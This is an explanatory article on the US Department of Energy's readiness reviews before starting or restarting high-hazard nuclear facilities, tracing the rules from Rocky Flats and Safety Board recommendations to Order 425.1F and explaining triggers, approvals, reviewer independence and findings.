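# Readiness reviews before starting or restarting high-hazard research operations

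## What a readiness review is and how the US Department of Energy came to require one

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) gave the nuclear company Oklo permission to load fuel into a new low-power test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, and start it. The decision followed a readiness review, which is a formal check that equipment, staff and procedures are fit for a hazardous operation to start or restart. People who do not run the operation carry out the check. According to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026), DOE used the review to confirm that Oklo's engineering, organisation and operations were ready for it to receive fuel and begin running the reactor safely. Such a review takes place after the builders have finished and the operators have trained, and it produces a report for the official who grants or refuses permission.

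Oklo's case is unusual because the company paid for its reactor privately and built it on private land. DOE owns most of the nuclear sites where it requires these reviews, including national laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores, and a contractor (a company or a university) usually runs the site. DOE writes its safety rules as numbered orders, which bind a contractor through its contract. When DOE replaces an order, the old version therefore stays in force at a site until DOE and the contractor change the contract. DOE's orders don't cover commercial power stations, because a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses them.

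DOE owns the site, wants the work done, and also judges whether the work is safe. It therefore has a motive to find that a facility is ready. Many of its rules for readiness reviews can be understood as attempts to keep safety judgments separate from the wish to get started.

### Analysing hazards, getting ready and checking

The Department of Energy's *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities* (2003) defines a nuclear facility as an activity or operation whose radioactive or fissionable material could endanger employees or the public. DOE sorts these facilities into hazard categories by the possible consequences of an accident, from 1 (the most serious) to 3. Each facility has a safety basis, which consists of the approved analysis of its hazards and the limits and controls it must operate under.

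A plutonium laboratory's safety basis might rely on a fan that keeps air flowing inwards so that dust cannot escape. Safety analysts work out why the fan matters and how much air it must move. The laboratory's managers then install and test the fan, write a procedure for when it fails, and train operators to follow it. The reviewers come after this work is finished. They read the test records, ask an operator what to do when the fan stops, and perhaps watch a drill. They check that the approved analysis describes the laboratory as it now stands and that the controls in it work, but they do not redo the analysis.

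Line management is responsible for getting the laboratory ready. DOE's current order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), defines line management as the unbroken chain of responsibility from the Secretary of Energy through program and field managers to contractors and subcontractors. Reviewers are therefore "independent" only in the sense that they have no direct responsibility for the work under review. They may work for DOE or even for the contractor, and they report to someone higher up the same chain.

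### Rocky Flats and the Safety Board

In the late 1980s safety problems stopped work at several of the plants that made material and parts for US nuclear weapons. The reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina shut down in 1988. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that shaped plutonium for warheads, suspended operations in November 1989. DOE had overseen the safety of this work largely by itself until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. This small independent agency examines DOE's defence nuclear sites and sends public recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. It cannot order DOE to act, but the Secretary must respond to its recommendations publicly.

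Recommendation 90-4, of May 1990, concerned Rocky Flats. The Board's chairman, John T. Conway (1990), in *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy*, described a plant that was preparing to restart in the wrong order. The contractor was redrawing safety systems, writing procedures and retraining operators all at once, although each of these tasks depends on the others. On the Board's latest visit no training lesson plan yet had approval, and trainers had submitted fewer than a third of them for review. Conway asked for an operational readiness review (ORR), DOE's older name for the fullest kind of readiness review, before the plant resumed work, and called this the usual practice after a long outage. The Board therefore did not invent the device. It asked DOE to apply an existing nuclear custom to a weapons plant, and it spelled out what the reviewers should look at:

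- whether the operating procedures were correct, and detailed enough for operators to follow to the letter;
- what the operators knew, judged from their examination papers and from oral questions by the reviewers themselves;
- the test and calibration records of safety systems;
- whether every change to the plant had found its way into the procedures and the training;
- whether each building's safety analysis still matched the building after those changes.

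The Department of Energy (1990) accepted within seven weeks and said the purpose of the review was to verify that the plant could safely resume plutonium operations. It chose to go building by building, beginning with Building 559, the chemistry laboratory. The contractor, EG&G, would first upgrade its safety arrangements, then test the systems without plutonium, then hold its own review, and then declare in writing that it was ready. DOE would complete its own review only after that.

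DOE's team conducted its review in the summer of 1991, before EG&G had finished. *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (Conway, 1991), a further recommendation numbered 91-4, called the review "premature and incomplete". EG&G had barely begun to check its own compliance with DOE's safety orders, so the reviewers had nothing to evaluate on that subject. They could not finish their work in some areas or begin it in others, and they listed deficiencies in seven major categories.

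The Board thought the team was competent and unbiased, and it agreed with DOE's conclusion that Building 559 was not ready. It also accepted that some deficiencies could always remain in a plant with several layers of protection. But it objected that a review of half-finished work cannot confirm anything. The team had usefully told EG&G what still needed attention, but EG&G's own managers should have known that already. DOE still lacked an independent judgment of the building in the state in which people would work there.

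In *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 91-4*, Secretary of Energy James Watkins (1991) accepted all of this. Before the team returned, EG&G had to declare in writing that it was ready, with a list of every open item and a date for closing each one. DOE's local office then had to inspect a sample of the work and give its own view in writing. Watkins (1992) reported that the second review had concluded overall that the building was ready, and that in February 1992 the Board found DOE's response adequate to protect the public.

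This was one laboratory in a large plant. By May 1992, Rocky Flats and its contractor had identified 2,805 environmental, safety and health issues, according to *Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a fact sheet from GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Of these, 1,573 needed a solution before plutonium work resumed, and 1,185 could wait. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board therefore kept Recommendation 90-4 in force for the other buildings, although DOE had declared it closed.

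### Recommendation 92-6

By 1992 DOE had held readiness reviews at several sites, but it still had no settled rule for when to hold one or what a good one involved. The Board praised a November 1991 notice from the Secretary as a start, then asked for more on 26 August 1992 in *Recommendation 92-6 to the Secretary of Energy* (Conway, 1992). The recommendation begins by stating that DOE remains responsible for protecting the public even when contractors do the work. Middle managers prepare a facility and conclude that it is ready, and the review then gives the people at the top a way to reach that conclusion independently. If the managers have done their job, the reviewers should find few faults, all quick to fix. By this reasoning, a long list of findings reflects badly on the managers as well as the plant.

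Most of the criticism fell on reviews that begin too early. Conway listed five harms:

- The review can mask incompetence among the managers of the contractor or of DOE.
- Managers come to use it to get ready, so that it becomes "a crutch for line management".
- Deficiencies that effective managers would have found earlier come to light late.
- People resort to measures that compensate for deficiencies when they should correct them.
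- The review loses its value as independent confirmation.

Conway gave no cases or figures for these harms. Building 559 is the obvious case behind them. It clearly shows a review that turned into a list of jobs for managers and had to be repeated, but it is much weaker evidence that early reviews push people towards stopgaps.

The Board wanted DOE to start its review only after the contractor's review was finished and there was a written statement that the facility was ready to operate. It wanted criteria that covered the scope of the review and the factors each expert would use to judge performance. It also wanted the reviewers to examine DOE's own field staff as well as the contractor's, because unqualified overseers are also a hazard. Finally, it wanted the reviewers to state whether the facility would operate in line with DOE's rules, and whether any departures from them had a written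 justification and formal approval.

Another of the Board's conditions was that no senior member of the review team be responsible for the work. DOE had been less strict in 1991 at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, where the managers responsible for the project held key positions on the review team. Watkins thought this acceptable because most of the team had no connection with the project. But a majority of outsiders is a weak safeguard if insiders lead the team.

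Conway ended by asking DOE to write rules for these reviews, on the principle that their purpose is to confirm readiness. He also asked it to say when a review is and is not necessary, and to include in every review plan the features the Board had described and those in Recommendation 90-4.

### From Order 5480.31 to Order 425.1F

DOE responded on 15 September 1993 with Order 5480.31, *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities*. It required an ORR before the first start of any new facility in hazard categories 1 to 3 and before several kinds of restart. Lesser cases needed only a readiness assessment, which was a lighter check. The order also applied the lesson of Building 559. Because an ORR verifies that line management has achieved readiness, line management first had to certify that it had. The contractor then reviewed the facility, DOE's managers confirmed their own readiness in writing,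 and DOE's team began its review last. A "manageable list" of unfinished corrections could remain if each had a firm schedule. The reviewers could also watch a few events, such as an emergency drill, before the review formally began.

Order 425.1, the Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities* (1995), replaced the 1993 order and states that readiness reviews "are not intended to be tools of line management to confirm readiness". The same sentence had appeared in the version of the 1993 order in DOE's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 92-6* (1993). The word "confirm" is a little confusing, because the Board wanted reviews to confirm readiness. The sentence means that managers should not depend on the reviewers to learn whether they are ready. By 2003 DOE had changed the wording to "achieve readiness", which is clearer,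 and added that the reviews provide "independent confirmation".

The value of the review depends on managers having checked the whole facility first. A review team has a few weeks and can look only at a sample of the procedures, operators and test records. If managers have already gone through everything, a clean sample is some evidence about the rest of the facility. If they have left the searching to the reviewers, the faults in the sample are probably a fraction of those in the facility, and correcting only those leaves the others in place. An earlier check by managers also means that a mistake has to get past two groups of people instead of one.

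Managers under pressure should seek outside help as early as possible, and the rule allows this. A contractor can invite any number of experts to find its faults, so long as it does not present their visit as the readiness review. The rule's main drawback is delay, because work done in sequence takes longer than work done in parallel.

In August 1999 the Board wrote to DOE again about problems in the way it was starting and restarting nuclear facilities, and the Deputy Secretary ordered the inquiry that led to the Department of Energy's *Report on Implementation Status of DOE Order 425.1A* (1999). DOE issued Order 425.1B in December 2000 and Order 425.1C in March 2003. In the 2003 order, DOE warned contractors against writing routine procedures to avoid a readiness assessment, and told them that they should not need to create similar reviews under another name. DOE probably included these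 warnings because it thought contractors would be tempted to do so.

Order 425.1D, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), added "verification" to the title. It stayed in force, with small changes, until it was replaced by Order 425.1E, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), which still covered hazard categories 1 to 3. In August 2025 DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy issued its own readiness order, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), which left out category 3. DOE made the same change for the whole department with Order 425.1F, which applies only to categories 1 and 2. It approved that order on 5 August 2026, twelve days after the news of Oklo's permission.

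The purpose paragraphs of the 2024 and 2026 orders no longer contain the sentence about tools of line management. Both orders still describe the review as a way to verify readiness, and both require the contractor to meet a set of prerequisites, or have approved temporary measures in their place, before the reviewers begin. Those prerequisites must now serve much of the old sentence's purpose, and how well they do so depends on who writes them and who checks that the contractor has met them.

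## Which starts need a review and who approves them

A contractor has prerequisites to meet only if its start needs a readiness review in the first place. In Order 425.1F the Department of Energy requires a review in hazard categories 1 and 2 before any of the following:

- the first start of a reactor;
- the first start of any other newly built facility that has a new safety basis of its own;
- the first start of an existing facility after its conversion to a new nuclear mission, again with a new safety basis;
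- a restart after a facility or operation has moved up into category 1 or 2;
- a restart after a DOE manager has ordered a shutdown for safety reasons;
- a restart after a shutdown of more than 24 months;
- a restart, or the start of a new activity, after a major modification;
- any other start or restart for which DOE's line management wants a review.

These triggers apply to single activities as well as whole buildings. If one process line in a plutonium laboratory has been idle for three years, restarting it can require a review even though the rest of the laboratory never stopped operating.

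In addition to the list, a general rule requires a review for every restart in the two categories unless it meets both conditions of an exemption. The restart must resume routine operations after a short interruption, such as maintenance under existing procedures, and operators must have approved procedures specifically for running the equipment in normal conditions. The contractor can then restart under its ordinary procedures. Without such an exemption, a laboratory that stopped for a week to change a filter would face several weeks of review.

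The Department of Energy leaves the definition of a "short" interruption to local procedures. Order 425.1D, issued in 2010, capped short interruptions at six months in category 1, or twelve with approval from headquarters, and at twelve months in category 2. The 2024 and 2026 orders have no such cap.

### Who gives permission

The startup approval authority is the official who may permit a start. The Department of Energy assigns this role according to what triggered the review. The Secretary of Energy or a designee approves the first start of any reactor.

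Most other new or troubled operations on DOE's own sites need permission from the safety basis approval authority, the DOE official who approves a facility's safety basis. This official or a designee approves the first start of other new facilities, conversions to a new mission, restarts after a rise in hazard category, restarts after a DOE-ordered shutdown, and any start that DOE selects for review.

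A senior contractor official approves the rest, including restarts after more than 24 months of shutdown, restarts and new activities after a major modification, and every case the table of approvals does not list. The rule is stricter away from DOE's sites, where Oklo built its reactor, and the head of the responsible headquarters program office, or a designee, approves everything there except a reactor's first start.

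The choice of approver also determines who conducts the review. When a contractor official has the authority, the contractor's own team conducts it and DOE does not send a team. The safety basis approval authority must still agree to the review plan, so DOE has some say in what the team examines. The contractor official then receives the final report and decides whether to approve the start. A contractor can therefore restart a category 1 facility after three idle years with a review by its own staff and approval from its own management.

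The reasoning for this division seems to be that DOE should judge new hazards and known safety problems, while the contractor can judge the restart of a facility that DOE has already approved once. This is reasonable for many restarts, but Rocky Flats was also an established plant restarting after a long shutdown.

### What the 2024 order required

Order 425.1E, which the Department of Energy approved in September 2024, also covered category 3 and set the idleness limit at 12 months. A site could extend the limit to 18 months if it made a case and two senior DOE officials agreed. The 12-month limit was already looser for category 1, the most hazardous facilities, because the Department of Energy (2003) had set limits of six months for category 1 and 12 for category 2. The category 1 limit is now 24 months, four times the 2003 limit.

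The 2024 order also kept more approvals within DOE. The head of the program office personally approved category 1 restarts after long idleness, but could designate someone else to approve those in category 2. DOE officials also approved restarts in both categories after a substantial modification. A senior contractor official could approve category 3 restarts after idleness or modification, and cases in any category that the order did not list, but only if DOE had agreed in advance.

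A new reactor's first start now needs permission from the Secretary or a designee. The 2024 order left that approval to the program office, as it did for any other new facility.

The test for modifications has become narrower. Under the 2024 order contractors had to consider whether a change was "substantial", and a change could be substantial without meeting DOE's separate definition of a major modification. Among the changes that called for this evaluation were:

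- a new hazard that needed new or altered safety controls;
- work in an area that the safety basis did not yet cover;
- an addition to a building that required a new or revised safety basis;
- the demolition of a facility.

Order 425.1F keeps only the test for a major modification, which comes from a DOE standard on designing safety into facilities. Under the old test, a laboratory had to consider a readiness review if it extended its work into the next room. The extension itself now requires a review only if it amounts to a major modification.

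### A laboratory idle for 15 months

Suppose a category 2 laboratory stops work because its program has run out of material, and the contractor wants to resume 15 months later. Nobody has modified the equipment, and DOE did not order the stop.

The laboratory has passed the 12-month limit in Order 425.1E, so the contractor reviews it, DOE then sends its own team, and the head of the program office or a designee decides whether to approve the restart. The contractor can avoid this only if DOE has already extended the limit to 18 months.

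The laboratory is nine months short of the idleness trigger in Order 425.1F. The general rule about restarts still applies, so the outcome depends on how the site defines a short interruption. If its procedures set the limit at six months, the laboratory needs a review. The case is not in the table of approvals, so the contractor's team carries out the review and a senior contractor official gives permission. If the procedures set the limit at 18 months and the operating instructions are adequate, the contractor can restart without a readiness review. Identical laboratories at different sites could therefore face different review requirements, but DOE would not have to send a team or give permission in either case.

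Contractors set the local definition in the procedures they write for carrying out Department of Energy (DOE) orders. In 2024, DOE required its field offices to approve those procedures, but the 2026 order only requires the head of the field office, or a designee, to review them.

The contractor might also argue that the laboratory was never shut down. Under a new definition in Order 425.1F, the Department of Energy does not count an idle facility as shut down if all of these conditions hold:

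- the important safety equipment works, and an effective programme of maintenance and checks has kept it working;
- an approved training programme has kept up the staff's skills and qualifications;
- the procedures for normal operation, alarms and emergencies are current;
- the safety basis controls, and the system for tracking changes to the facility, are fully in place;
- managers have identified any remaining gaps in readiness, put temporary measures in place and are tracking the corrections.

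This is stricter than the Department of Energy's August 2025 version for its Office of Nuclear Energy, which required only a maintenance programme, a training programme and current procedures. There is a good argument for the idea, because the problem with idleness is that equipment deteriorates, people forget and documents go out of date. A laboratory that has prevented all of this may be as safe to restart as one that stopped last month. But these conditions are also much of what a readiness review checks, so letting the contractor alone decide that they hold would leave the reviewers' main questions to the contractor.

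The order does not specify who decides. The effect of the decision is also unclear, because DOE defines a restart as resuming work that serves the facility's mission, whether or not there was a shutdown. A contractor whose laboratory had been idle for three years could use the new definition to avoid the 24-month trigger but might still need a review under the general rule.

If the same laboratory were in category 3, the 2024 order would still require a review after 15 months of idleness, although DOE could leave the approval to a senior contractor official and waive its own part of the review. The 2026 order would not apply to the laboratory. The contractor would still need a safety basis, because the federal nuclear safety rule (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires one in all three categories. But there would no longer be a department-wide requirement for an independent check, before a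 restart, that the people and equipment match the safety basis. The Department of Energy (1995) was already lenient with category 3 restarts, requiring the fullest kind of review only when its officials thought one appropriate.

If DOE ordered the shutdown for safety reasons, its length no longer matters. A category 2 laboratory needs a DOE review under both orders, even after a week. Under the 2024 order, permission to restart had to come from an official of similar rank to the one who ordered the shutdown, or of higher rank if the program office wished. Under the 2026 order, the safety basis approval authority or a designee may give permission, whoever ordered the shutdown. The 2024 order also required a review for a category 3 laboratory, but the 2026 order does not.

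The trigger for ordered shutdowns does not apply when a contractor stops work voluntarily, even after a serious error. Earlier orders had triggers based on the error itself. The 1995 order required a review after a shutdown caused by operations outside the safety basis. In 2010 the Department of Energy (DOE) required one after the violation of a safety limit, a type of operating limit that guards against a release of radioactive material. Neither trigger appears in the 2024 or 2026 order. Their removal may encourage contractors to stop early, which is good for safety, but DOE now has to notice the event and ask for a review.

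A real laboratory's contract determines which of these answers applies, and some contracts may still contain the 2010 order. DOE gave sites one year to comply with Order 425.1E, starting when it revised its standard on conducting readiness reviews. The 2026 order still cites the 2010 edition of that standard, so the year had probably not begun when DOE replaced Order 425.1E. Under the 2010 order, the category 2 laboratory would need at least a readiness assessment by DOE because it had been idle for more than 12 months.

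### How triggers fail

A contractor can avoid a review by treating a start as routine, or by giving it a check with another name. The best evidence that this happened comes from the inquiry of 1999. Glauthier (1999), in *Readiness Review Program Follow-up Actions*, passed on the Safety Board's complaint that DOE's field offices and contractors sometimes took "extraordinary steps" to avoid reviews, which they saw as an administrative burden. The sites' own reports gave the complaint some support:

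- In Idaho the contractor had a "Contractor Expanded Review" for starts that did not need DOE's approval, and DOE's assessors warned that it must not take the place of a required review.
- Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, used several names for its contractor's reviews.
- Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was starting some nuclear work under lesser requirements that its managers did not regard as readiness assessments.
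- At Richland, in Washington State, one contractor's screening rules made it more likely that a start would wrongly escape review.

The inquiry identified no unsafe start that resulted from these practices. This is only modestly reassuring, because the field offices were largely assessing themselves, mostly from documents and interviews, and the summary does not include a count of the starts that bypassed review. However, the inquiry is fairly good evidence that people at several sites found ways around the triggers when the wording allowed it.

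Glauthier and the inquiry team attributed part of the problem to DOE and its contractors often choosing the type of review late, when schedules and the incentives tied to them strongly influenced the choice. The remedy was a startup notification report, in which the contractor regularly listed the starts it expected over at least the next year and proposed a level of review for each. DOE already expected these reports, but its officials had reviewed very few and formally approved none, and the Idaho contractor could not find most of its own.

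The 2024 order required the report twice a year and barred any review from beginning until DOE had approved the report. The 2026 order drops the report. The contractor now tells DOE which reviews it expects and sends a notice with the review plan, normally 90 days before the review. Both steps apply to starts that the contractor already thinks need a review. The contractor must also justify its decision about whether a review is necessary, but the deadline is set by the date of the review, so it is of little use when the contractor decides against one. DOE can still ask for a review of any start in the two categories, and it still forbids contractors to substitute reviews of their own invention. To request a review or enforce that ban, DOE officials have to hear about the start in time, perhaps from DOE staff who work at the site.

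*Planning and Achieving Operational Readiness* (2007), by EFCOG, an association of DOE contractors, describes how the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee decided which review a start needed. A board of plant staff compared each proposed start with written criteria and assigned it to a checklist, one of two levels of readiness assessment, or a full operational readiness review. The checklist did not count as a readiness assessment. A management board could sometimes replace the lighter assessment with a checklist, but replacing a full review with an assessment required an exemption from DOE's order. The plant therefore had the most discretion over whether a start got any independent review. Processes that it had kept operable under a "Continuing Operations Plan" did not go through this screening.

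Gradual change is harder to catch because each step can fall below the threshold. Over two years, a laboratory might replace a third of its operators, rewrite its procedures and install a different furnace without ever making a major modification. The 2010 order dealt with this better than its successors because it had sites consider changes in equipment, procedures, training and staffing as well as in the safety basis. EFCOG describes a partial safeguard at Y-12, where staff had to reconsider the level of review whenever the scope of a planned start changed, but this doesn't help with a facility that never stops. One remedy would be to compare the facility with its condition at the last readiness review instead of its condition before the latest change.

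None of the last three orders gives a reason for the length of its idleness limit, and nothing in particular happens to equipment or people's memory at 12 or 24 months. Managers can also plan around numerical limits. A laboratory idle for 23 months could run one small batch and restart the count, because Order 425.1F sets no minimum amount of work for ending a shutdown. A contractor could also keep its stock of nuclear material just below the quantity that would put a facility in category 2. This would reduce the hazard much more if the excess material left the site than if it went to the building next door. Glauthier reported no case of either practice.

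Fixed limits are still easier to enforce than judgments about what is short or routine. Anyone can compare a date in a logbook with a 12-month limit, and the avoidance of reviews found in 1999 relied mostly on unclear wording about when one was necessary. DOE's field offices could restore much of the old protection for category 2 by pressing contractors to define a short interruption with a number, such as the 12 months the 2010 order allowed.

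## How a review is carried out, from prerequisites to permission

Under Order 425.1F, the process starts when the contractor submits its notice and review plan, normally 90 days before the review. Officials then have about 30 days to approve the plan, which leaves two months to assemble a team and finish preparing the facility. A DOE review normally takes three weeks, so a facility can go from notice to final report in about 16 weeks.

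The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) used to recommend a much longer preparation period. Its *Guide to Good Practices for Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2003), a handbook for review team leaders, described an ideal timeline that began a year ahead. In that timeline, DOE and the contractor each wrote a plan about six months before DOE's review, and the DOE team settled its methods about three months before. The contractor held its own review eight weeks before DOE's and aimed to finish correcting the problems it found three weeks before DOE's review began.

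### The plan and the prerequisites

The plan sets the physical and administrative boundaries of the review, lists the equipment and safety programmes inside them, and proposes interviews, demonstrations and drills. It must cover every core requirement (the standard subjects of a DOE review) or justify leaving any out. The contractor uses a graded approach, so the depth of the review depends on how complex the start is and how mature the site's safety programmes are. If a site's radiation protection programme has served similar laboratories for years, the reviewers might check only that it now covers the new one. This saves effort, but the reviewers are then assuming that a programme that works in one building will work in another.

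Under the 2026 order, the contractor writes this plan even when a Department of Energy (DOE) team will carry out the review, in which case DOE's safety basis approval authority must approve it. Under the 2024 order, DOE managers wrote the plan for a DOE review, and the team then wrote a second document with the criteria each expert would apply and the evidence that would show whether the facility met them. The single plan that replaced these two documents is quicker to write and approve. But the contractor now proposes which of its own drills DOE will watch, and the order no longer requires anyone to write down the experts' criteria, which the Safety Board had asked for in 1992. A careful team leader will probably write them down anyway.

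The plan also lists the prerequisites, which must be specific and measurable. The Department of Energy says in Order 425.1F that they should include checks of engineering reviews, safety basis controls, procedures, training, working equipment and tests of whole systems working together. "All 12 operators have passed a practical test on the current fan-failure procedure" is a much better prerequisite than "Operators are trained", because anyone can check it against the training records, while people can argue about what "trained" means.

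*Achieving Readiness for Nuclear Facilities Operation* (2017), from the U.S. Department of Energy's environmental clean-up office, observes that most sites knew they needed a formal readiness review, but few realised they also needed a process for becoming ready. It describes that process as defining the requirements, gathering evidence that the facility meets them, and having someone verify the evidence. It gives sample expectations in 22 subject areas. For example, the engineers who look after particular safety systems are expected to have written duties, training records and a procedure for periodically checking that each system can do its job. The document recommends starting to plan for readiness during the design of a new facility.

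A contractor that has not met a prerequisite can still proceed if it has an approved compensatory measure, which is a temporary arrangement that provides protection until the permanent one is ready. For example, if an automatic airflow alarm is not ready, an operator might read the gauge every 15 minutes. The Safety Board warned in 1992 against using such measures in place of corrections. The 2026 order does not specify who must approve a compensatory measure for an unmet prerequisite, so the plan would be a sensible place to specify it.

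The last step before the review is permission to begin. A DOE team gets it from the safety basis approval authority, and a contractor team gets it from the senior contractor official who will decide whether operations can start. The 2024 order also required the contractor to certify in writing that the facility was ready, and required DOE's managers to verify that the contractor had met the prerequisites and that DOE's own field staff were prepared. The 2026 order no longer requires that certificate, although DOE had insisted on one before its reviewers returned to Building 559 at Rocky Flats. An official can still refuse to authorise a review if there is no evidence of readiness, but a signed certificate makes a named manager answerable if the reviewers then find many faults.

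### Choosing the reviewers

The head of DOE's field office, or a designee, chooses the leader of a DOE team, and the leader chooses the members. Reviewers need technical knowledge and experience in the subject they assess, an understanding of how to assess performance, and knowledge of the facility. These requirements conflict somewhat with the need for independence, because the people who know a plutonium laboratory best usually work in or oversee it.

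Under the 2024 order, no reviewer from DOE or the contractor could assess a facility, activity or operation for which they were directly responsible. The 2026 order keeps this ban for DOE team leaders and for everyone on a contractor's team, but applies it to other members of a DOE team only "to the maximum extent possible". A DOE official who oversees fire protection at a laboratory could therefore help to assess that laboratory's fire protection if the team leader had nobody else, but the contractor's fire protection manager could not do so on a contractor's team.

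The order gives no reason for the difference. The best argument for the looser rule is that some specialities have few experts, such as people who can judge whether a new process might set off an accidental chain reaction. A strict bar could delay a review or hand the subject to someone who barely understands it. But under the looser rule, an official may have to report that their own oversight was poor. The order doesn't require the leader to record an exception or explain it to the official who will approve the start. Naming any such reviewer in the final report would remove much of the problem.

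In 2003, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) gave team leaders advice that was far stricter than either order: reject any candidate with an actual or perceived conflict of interest. Actual conflicts included having mentored the facility's staff in an area under review. A perceived conflict could arise from having once worked there or having served on an earlier panel that examined the facility's safety analysis. Applied literally, this advice would exclude many of the people who already understand the facility, so DOE had the team learn about it during a visit before the review.

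The choice of leader raises a similar difficulty, because a DOE team has to judge the field office's staff as well as the contractor, and the head of that office now chooses the team's leader. Under the 2024 order, DOE's managers proposed a leader in the review plan, which the startup approval authority had to approve. For a new facility in category 1 or 2, that authority was the head of a program office.

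### The core requirements

Order 425.1F has 14 core requirements. They fall roughly into six groups:

| Subject | Core requirements |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | Conduct of operations, procedures and work control; the startup plan |
| Equipment | Conduct of engineering, including maintenance, spare parts and control of modifications |
| People | Training and qualifications of workers and managers |
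| Hazards | Nuclear safety; criticality safety; fire protection; radiation protection; emergency planning and drills; other safety and health programmes |
| Finding and correcting faults | Contractor assurance; quality assurance |
| DOE's oversight | Qualifications of DOE's field staff; DOE's management systems |

Many of the requirements are practical. Operators must use only the latest revision of each procedure, and the procedures must reflect every modification to the equipment. If maintenance jobs are still open when the contractor declares the facility ready, someone must have considered whether leaving them open could affect operations. Tools and critical spare parts must be available.

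Criticality safety aims to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The contractor must show that each process with fissionable material will stay below the point where a chain reaction can sustain itself, under both normal and credible abnormal conditions. If material could build up unnoticed, perhaps in a ventilation duct, there must be procedures for detecting and measuring it.

The startup plan covers what happens after permission is granted, including any gradual increase in operations and extra supervision. Contractor assurance is the contractor's system for finding its own deficiencies and resolving those that others find. Reviewers look at this system because a facility will stay safe after startup only if people notice when something goes wrong.

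The reviewers put seven cross-cutting questions to each subject:

- Has DOE approved the programme's documents, where its rules require approval?
- Have staff put the procedures into practice, with clear responsibilities?
- Are there enough qualified people?
- Are there adequate facilities and equipment?
- Do managers and workers know enough, judging by examinations, interviews and direct observation?
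- Do they understand the safety requirements and show through their actions that they take them seriously?
- Does someone assess the programme periodically, and does the contractor resolve the problems that come up?

The questions stop reviewers from treating a well-written programme as a working one. A radiation protection programme with excellent manuals can still fail the question about people if the laboratory works three shifts and has only two qualified technicians. A plan that leaves nothing out requires 98 separate judgments (14 subjects times seven questions), and the team normally has one week on site, so the graded approach and the choice of sample matter a great deal. The contractor can also leave out some of the seven questions if it justifies this in the plan.

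DOE marks the two requirements about its own oversight "DOE Only", so a contractor team conducting the sole review has no duty to examine DOE's field staff. The order doesn't assign the job to anyone else, though the Safety Board had wanted reviewers to look at those staff. The omission is most awkward when there is only a contractor review, because DOE then relies mainly on its field staff for information about the facility.

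### Three weeks of review

A DOE team normally spends the first week reading documents, the second on site, and the third writing its report. The plan may set a different schedule if the contractor starts the operation in stages. The order sets no standard schedule for a contractor's team, which works from its own approved plan.

A review is performance-based when the team judges readiness partly by watching people do the work. The methods come from the 2010 edition of DOE's standard on readiness reviews. The 2026 order does not make that standard binding. Under the 2024 order, a site that wanted to use other methods had to document them and get DOE's approval.

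Under the previous edition, the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000), the team decided in advance which documents to read, which people to interview and which parts of a shift to watch for each subject. Reviewers also judged operators as they checked equipment, went through dry runs and carried out simulated operations at the team leader's request (U.S. Department of Energy, 2000). It was often appropriate to watch an exercise in which something went wrong.

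At the plutonium laboratory with the safety fan, the drill is the most informative step. The shift crew responds to a simulated failure while the reviewer watches whether they follow the procedure, whether its steps can be done in the order written, and whether the alarm is audible over the machinery, which a document review alone would probably not show.

Observing operators works best in combination with interviews and examination records. Operators know they are being judged and may have rehearsed, especially if the contractor proposed the drill months earlier. A good performance by one crew is also limited evidence about the others. Interviews are harder to rehearse because a reviewer can follow up an odd answer, and examination records cover people the team never meets.

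The U.S. Department of Energy advised sites to give each reviewer a counterpart, a member of the site's staff who knew the subject, found the right people and documents, and told managers about emerging problems. The review team also shared possible findings with the site during the review. This prevents mistakes such as reporting that a test never took place when the record was in another office. But a counterpart could also try to talk a reviewer out of a real problem or have it corrected before it reached the report.

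*Conduct of the DOE Operational Readiness Review*, a passage from the U.S. Department of Energy's 2000 standard, required the final report to include any deficiency that led to a finding, even if managers had already acted on it. This is a good rule because a fault that takes ten minutes to correct may still be evidence that managers did not check their own facility, and the official who approves the start should know about it.

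### What counts as a finding

Under the 2026 order, a failure to meet a stated requirement is a finding only if it is a systematic failure to set up or carry out an adequate programme or control, or if it could have an unacceptable effect on the safety of people, the facility or the environment. Small errors therefore do not automatically become findings. The 2024 definition used the phrase "significant failure" in the second case. The 2026 order drops "significant", which makes the definition slightly broader.

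A pre-start finding must be corrected before operations begin so that they are safe from the start. A post-start finding concerns a longer-term problem or a programme that may deteriorate, and the contractor may correct it after the start under an approved plan. The order refers reviewers to the 2010 standard for criteria that distinguish the two. Two older DOE checklists show how such criteria work.

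The initial screening in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Pre-Start and Post Start Determination Criteria for ORRs* (2003) covered whether the problem involved a safety system or anything named in the facility's operating limits, whether it could lead to releases above the permitted amounts, and whether a fault in ordinary equipment could interfere with safety equipment. Further questions in the department's *Prestart and Post-Start Determination Criteria for Operational Readiness Reviews* (1996) dealt with the consequences. One was whether, if the item failed, an operator would have to act within ten minutes to prevent or limit an accident described in the safety analysis. Another was whether losing the item would take the facility outside that analysis or its operating limits.

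In an invented example, the procedure for a fan-failure drill sends an operator to read an airflow gauge that the contractor moved to the next room six months ago. The operator loses four minutes looking for it. The reviewer checks other procedures and finds two more that give the old location. The contractor has broken the requirement that procedures reflect all modifications, and three cases suggest that the failure is systematic, so the reviewer writes a finding. It is a pre-start finding because it involves a safety system and a response that may be urgent.

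The contractor corrects the three procedures, retrains the operators and repeats the drill. If it also looks for the cause, it may discover that engineers approve modifications on a form that never reaches the people who write procedures. It would then need to check the laboratory's other recent modifications for the same mistake before the start. Changing the form across the site could reasonably be left as a post-start finding, with an owner and a due date.

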